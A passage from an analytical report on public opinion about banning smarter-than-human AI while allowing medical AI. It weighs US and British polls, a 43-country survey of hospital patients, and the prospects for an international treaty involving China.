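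Party leaders could change opinion more than events could. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. Around the end of May, YouGov had found a gap of only 5 points, 71% to 66%. Between those polls, President Trump publicly resisted calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. But the two polls came from different pollsters, and Annenberg had found a gap of more than 20 points on regulation as early as the spring. The share of its Republican respondents who wanted more regulation then rose from 53% to 58%. If Republicans are about 40% of voters, a 20-point fall in their support for a ban would lower overall support by about 8 points.

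### How many points each threat could move

The table ranks the threats by their largest plausible effect on support for holding back superhuman AI. The figures are rough estimates based on the evidence above, and the one for a campaign is closer to a guess.

| Threat | Plausible effect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign against the ban | 5 to 20 points down, perhaps more | The slaughterhouse surveys; nothing on AI itself |
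| Changes in the public mood | About 11 points in a year, recently towards more worry | Quinnipiac's repeated question |
| Preambles and loaded wording | Up to 10 points down | Elsey and Moss's neutral question |
| Party leaders | About 8 points down | A supposed 20-point fall among Republicans |
| Acquiescence | 3 to 8 points down, for agree/disagree questions only | The reversed AIMS question |
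| Opt-in samples | Up to 6 points either way | Polls on the pace of AI |
| Uninformed respondents | About 2 points up | The Future of Life Institute survey without low scorers |

Only a campaign against the ban could plausibly remove a 64% majority by itself. Several smaller effects could do it together, such as 7 points from wording and 8 from party leaders. But the effects overlap, so adding up the whole column would overstate the potential loss of support. For example, a campaign would probably include Republican leaders. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, hardly applies to the 64%. That figure also already includes part of the effect of a preamble, because respondents had read about benefits as well as risks. The weaker majorities in agree/disagree polls are more vulnerable.

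### Whether the issue moves votes

People can hold an opinion firmly without caring enough to vote on it. When Third Way asked voters about their concerns, the pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half. Children falling victim to online predators ranked first, followed by the rising cost of living and, just behind that, scams against older people. Whittaker concludes that voters care most about immediate threats to their families, money and personal information.

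This ranking probably understates concern about superhuman AI. The phrase "pace of AI development" is so abstract that someone who fears losing control of AI might not recognize that fear in it. Third Way also did its survey in July, before or just after the Hugging Face break-in. And voters in the same survey did care about regulating advanced systems, with 58% strongly supporting safety standards for the most powerful models, though more (74%) strongly supported protecting victims of scams and deepfakes.

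Neither party has yet persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle it. A voter who wants AI restricted therefore has no obvious party to vote for, even though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Ortutay and Sanders also found that people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over, and younger people are less likely to vote.

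The November 2026 midterm elections are consistent with this. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. These issues are much closer to the top worries on Third Way's list than to a ban on superintelligence. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

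Transformer also found that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and that industry groups did poorly. Candidates therefore don't seem to suffer for backing restrictions, which matters to legislators who are already sympathetic. Other legislators can ignore the majority who support a ban with little risk, at least until an opponent makes it an issue.

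## Whether the pattern holds outside the United States

British polls look much like American ones. Most Britons support banning AI smarter than humans, and most welcome AI that helps detect cancer. Hospital patients in many other countries accept medical AI as long as doctors stay in charge, but there is little evidence on whether people there want a ban on superhuman AI.

Opinion abroad matters because a ban in the United States alone would leave companies elsewhere free to build superhuman AI. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would need support in several countries. In Britain, a private member's bill would ban superintelligent AI and require the government to seek a global ban. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law.

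### British polls on smarter-than-human AI

The most direct British evidence comes from a YouGov survey of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. The sponsor was a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its summary, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), and a news report by Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, give these levels of support:

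- 87% for a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release
- 75% for prohibiting AI that can escape from its environment
- 73% for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence
- 63% for prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful
- 60% for prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans

The 60% is close to the 63% that the Sentience Institute found for a similar ban in the United States. But the summary leaves out the exact questions and the shares who were opposed or unsure. If people's tendency to agree with survey statements added 8 points, the most that the American results suggest, true support would be 52%, barely a majority. The 73% is hard to interpret because someone who wants to halt "quick development" may only want development to be slower.

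Britons were more willing to ban AI that escapes control than AI that is merely very intelligent. At least 15% supported the first ban but not the second. This fits the American demand for a guaranteed off switch and suggests that a treaty might be more popular if it described the danger as loss of control.

Opposition to superintelligence was weaker in 2024, when the polling company Public First asked UK adults about trying to create it. Dupont and colleagues report that 51% called this a bad idea and 21% a good one, while 60% called it dangerous. Forty percent hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence.

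In the same report, only 17% wanted to ban new AI research immediately and 40% thought such a ban a bad idea, although around half were open to one at some point. It was the only policy tested that had more opponents than immediate supporters. At least 34% of adults must have thought that creating superintelligence was a bad idea without wanting to ban AI research now. They might support a narrow ban that spares other AI, or no ban at all.

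The British public has probably become more worried since 2024, when 40% wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep the current pace and 10% wanted to speed up. By December 2025, 65% said that AI was developing too fast, almost the same as the American figure, according to a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults described in Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*. The two British questions differ, though, and complaining about the pace of AI is easier than choosing a policy of slowing it.

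Demand for regulation has risen too. When a survey asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% of adults chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. This result is often overstated. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* describes it as support for laws on AI, and *UK Compass* uses similar terms, but a person can feel reassured by a law without thinking it necessary. A better figure is the 85% in *UK Compass* who said Britain needs stronger laws to make AI safe, when the alternative was voluntary industry guidelines. As in the American polls, a ban was not among the options.

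### When caution means letting China lead

British support for caution falls sharply when the question includes its drawbacks. When Dupont and colleagues made people choose between two policies, 43% chose developing AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead, while 39% chose moving rapidly so that Britain would have the world's most powerful systems.

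A large majority favors caution when the question doesn't mention a rival country. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, polled 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, and 89% put safety before speed when rolling out AI products. The mention of China in the other question may well account for much of the 46-point gap, but it can't account for all of it, because the two questions also differ in date and subject.

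This could make a treaty more popular than a national ban, because a treaty that bound China would remove the main reason to race. Britons also seem to accept the kind of monitoring a treaty would need. In Public First's polling, 68% wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety, and 63% wanted governments to track data centres or advanced chips that could be used to develop advanced AI. ControlAI found 76% support for monitoring large computer clusters. None of these questions mentioned what the monitoring would cost or whether foreign inspectors would be allowed into British data centres.

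### British views on AI in medicine

Cancer detection is among the most popular uses of AI in Britain. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports the first of two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on specific uses of AI. Nine in ten of the more than 4,000 British adults surveyed said using AI to detect the risk of cancer was beneficial, but 56% were concerned about relying on it.

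The second survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), questioned 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. It used a randomly recruited panel, so its sample is better than those of the polls on a ban. Perceived benefits still outweighed concerns for software that assesses cancer risk from a scan, but 64% now worried that overreliance on the technology would erode professional judgement. For robotic care assistants, which would do physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes, perceived benefits outweighed concerns in the first survey but not in the second.

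The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey asked people to choose between pairs of AI applications. It concludes that the application itself generally influenced their choices more than the risks or benefits attached to it. Detecting cancer was one of the favourites. If people judge AI by the job it does, a law that treated a narrow cancer tool and a general-purpose model differently could surprise Britons as much as Americans.

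British and American levels of support for using AI in diagnosis are similar. Dupont and colleagues found that 38% of UK adults supported using AI to diagnose patients, 35% were opposed and 27% were unsure. Support rose to 65% if people could choose whether to use it and to 73% if a doctor double-checked the result. All three levels of support are within 4 points of the American ones. Over two-thirds were opposed if patients were forced to use it. Reliability was the main worry, with 77% concerned about incorrect diagnoses, while 59% thought an AI might not treat patients sympathetically.

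Enthusiasm is much lower when people consider AI in health care as a whole. The Health Foundation, a British charity, found in 2025 that 55% of the public thought technology improves the quality of care. The share who expected AI to improve care had risen only slightly from an earlier 33%. Still, *UK Compass* found more positive than negative views of AI in only five of 18 areas, and health care was one of them.

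Medical AI also depends on patient records, and Britons are divided on sharing them. *UK Compass* found a gap of only 7 points between those for and against sharing National Health Service data with technology companies to improve services. An exemption from a ban would let companies build medical tools, but they would still need access to patient data to train them.

### How many Britons hold both views

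Some British politicians hold the split view. Perrigo quotes a statement by 16 lawmakers from both major parties that accompanied the ControlAI poll. The lawmakers welcome "specialised AIs", including those that advance science and medicine, and contrast them with superintelligent systems that would endanger security.

For the public, the overlap rule gives these limits:

| View on superhuman AI | View on medical AI | Minimum | If unrelated | Maximum |
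|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating it is a bad idea (51%, Dupont and colleagues) | Supports AI diagnosis if a doctor double-checks it (73%, Dupont and colleagues) | 24% | 37% | 51% |
| Creating it is a bad idea (51%, Dupont and colleagues) | Supports AI diagnosis with no condition (38%, Dupont and colleagues) | 0% | 19% | 38% |
| Prohibit it (60%, ControlAI) | Supports AI diagnosis if a doctor double-checks it (73%, Dupont and colleagues) | 33% | 44% | 60% |
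| Prohibit it (60%, ControlAI) | AI for detecting cancer risk is beneficial (about 90%, Alan Turing Institute) | about 50% | 54% | 60% |

The last row comes closest to showing a British majority for the split view. But it combines surveys taken about two years apart, and "nine in ten" is rounded, so the minimum could be a few points below 50%. Respondents can also call a tool beneficial without wanting the law to protect it.

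The first two rows are useful because Public First covered both subjects in the same round of polling. On its figures, a majority could hold both views only if almost everyone who opposed creating superintelligence also supported double-checked AI diagnosis, which is unlikely. But this result depends a good deal on undecided people, since 28% called superintelligence neither a good idea nor a bad one. Public First ran four polls across Britain and the United States, so different people may have answered the two sets of questions. If the same people answered both, the company could count how many held both views.

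### Hospital patients in 43 countries

The largest international survey of patients found the same preference for medical AI under a doctor's control. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals between February and November 2023. Staff handed out paper questionnaires in 26 languages, often in radiology departments.

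Overall, 68% of patients were positive about doctors having certified AI software available as a second opinion, and 55% were positive about such software diagnosing cancer. When asked to imagine an AI as accurate as a doctor, 73% wanted the two to make a diagnosis together with the doctor deciding, 7% wanted doctors alone, and 4% wanted AI alone. In the United States, Quinnipiac found similarly little demand for AI alone when it asked about scans.

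The percentages below, worked out from the published counts, show how views vary by continent:

| Location of hospital | Patients | Positive about AI as a second opinion | Positive about AI diagnosing cancer | Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2,284 | 76% | 61% | 45% |
| Europe | 5,764 | 72% | 55% | 36% |
| Australia | 221 | 69% | 49% | 37% |
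| South America | 1,336 | 66% | 48% | 39% |
| Asia | 3,473 | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Africa | 728 | 58% | 51% | 42% |

Most patients on every continent favored using AI for a second opinion. Support for using it to diagnose cancer fell just short of a majority in South America and Australia, where about a quarter of patients were negative about it, compared with 12% to 19% elsewhere. Asian patients were among the least enthusiastic about AI second opinions, but they were the only group in which most would trust AI with a vital decision. Two-thirds of them still wanted the doctor to have the final say on a diagnosis.

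These numbers describe patients at particular hospitals who agreed to take part, so they don't measure national opinion. Busch and colleagues attributed about 22% of the variation in attitudes to differences between hospitals. With 74 hospitals, that makes the sample equivalent to only a few hundred independent answers and gives a margin of error of very roughly 5 points, compared with less than 1 point for a simple random sample of the same size. The overall majority for AI cancer diagnosis is therefore uncertain, but the majority for a second opinion is clear among patients like these.

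The sickest patients had the most negative views of AI in medicine. Of the 199 in very poor health who answered, 56% had a negative view, compared with 7% of those in very good health. This is some evidence against the idea that people with the most to gain from new treatments would be the keenest on a medical exemption. But very ill patients may have been thinking more about their own care, where they could fear losing contact with a doctor, than about research into new drugs.

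The fieldwork is also old for this subject. One of the study's senior researchers told the German science news service idw that attitudes may have changed as language models advanced. The team has begun a follow-up with the same questionnaire. The survey did not cover superhuman AI, so it is relevant only to support for medical AI.

### China and the prospects for a treaty

China is the most important country for a treaty after the United States, but good evidence on Chinese attitudes to a ban is hard to find. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), by researchers in Germany and Taiwan, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, but asked about military AI. Respondents judged six scenarios that varied in how lethal the AI was and how much control humans kept. The study calls opinion "conditionally permissive" and reports moderate differences between countries.

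The study found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This should worry people who want a ban. Perhaps some people who fear AI also fear being without it when a rival has it. If so, growing alarm about superhuman AI could increase support for a national project to build it first, at least in countries that see themselves as threatened. The same people might still accept a treaty that bound their rivals. These are guesses, because opinions about military AI may not carry over to superhuman AI.

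Comparing answers between China and Western democracies would be difficult even with identical questions. Some Chinese respondents may hesitate to contradict what they take to be government policy, which would distort answers about a ban more than answers about AI that reads medical scans. Online samples in China may also overrepresent educated people in cities. Agreeing that "the government should prohibit it" also means something different where people trust the state to carry out a ban. In Britain, 80% of people distrust the government's ability to control AI, according to *UK Compass*, yet most want stronger laws.

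*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks respondents whether their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. That question would suit a survey about a treaty. To test the split view, pollsters would also need to ask each person about a named medical use and offer three policies on superhuman AI: a ban whatever other countries do, a ban only if the United States and China both join, and no ban. People who chose the second option would support a treaty but not a national law, and current polls can't show how many people hold that position.
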